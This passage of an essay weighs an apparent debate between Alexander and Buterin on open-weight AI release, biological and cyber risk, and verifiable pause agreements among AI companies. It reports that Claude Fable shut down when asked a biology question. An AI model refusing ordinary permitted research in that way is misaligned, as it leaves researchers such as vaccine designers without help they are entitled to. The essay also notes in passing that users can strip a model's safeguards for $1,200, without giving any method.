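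Alexander himself raises the best counterargument, that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI makes attacks twice as deadly and the time it makes them a thousand times as deadly. That increase takes about nine doublings. Suppose someone attempts an attack every two years on average. If deadliness doubles every 4.7 months, the pace AISI measured for hacking tasks, this warning period lasts about three and a half years, and the chance of no attempt during it is about 17%. If deadliness doubles every two months, the period lasts 18 months and the chance is 47%. These inputs are guesses, and Alexander may be right that AI would make attempts more common. But even a 17% chance is too high when the next attack could kill millions.

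A ban would also work less well than he suggests, because a government can forbid new releases but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. This matters less in computer security, where defenders can use stronger models to fix every flaw an old one can find. Biological defences take longer to deploy. At the 2020–23 pace of the American sewage network, a national protection takes about three years, so a 6.5-month head start would cut exposure only from 36 months to 29.5. Delaying an open release by a few months therefore does little in biology, where the delay would have to last until the filters, vaccines and DNA screening were in place.

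Open access may also help defenders less in biology than in computing. A small company can run GLM-5.3 on its own code, but a school would still have to buy air filters even if it had the best biology model. But researchers who design vaccines do lose something when companies restrict their models. Alexander complains that Claude Fable shut down when asked a biology question, though he says it has since become slightly more graceful.

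A natural compromise would be to set different rules for computing and biology. According to Alexander, over a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it supports open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". Separate rules are hard to apply because a general model covers both subjects, and if users can remove its safeguards for $1,200, training it to refuse biology questions won't work. The best argument against restricting AI in biology now is that there is still only weak evidence that it helps beginners in a real laboratory, but the studies testing this used models from mid-2025.

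### What should change each side's mind

Anthropic could settle part of the dispute over restricted release by publishing the share of the 10,000 or more flaws found by its chosen defenders that most users had patched by 17 August, when SC Media reported GLM-5.3's launch. If that share was around 90%, Buterin should accept that keeping a model from the public protected people who never had access to it. If it was below half, Anthropic should accept that defenders mostly failed to use the time gained by restricting the model, and that faster patching deserves more effort than longer secrecy.

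The next strong open-weight release will be a chance to test the claim that open models help defenders. Security firms that investigate break-ins could record how often attackers used the model, and surveys could ask how many small organizations used it to check their own systems. If break-ins at small organizations rose sharply while only a few percent of them had used the model for defense, open access would be helping attackers more, and Buterin should say so. If a third of them had used it to find and fix serious flaws, people who want to restrict such models would have to explain how else those organizations would have gotten that help.

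Plan C needs evidence that rivals can trust each other. The leading companies could sign an agreement now that specifies the point at which they will stop and lets outsiders check that they have. If they kept to it through a trial pause of a month or two, Buterin's main practical objection would be much weaker. If the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects arrives in 2027 and no such agreement exists, Alexander should conclude that the careful companies are only racing.
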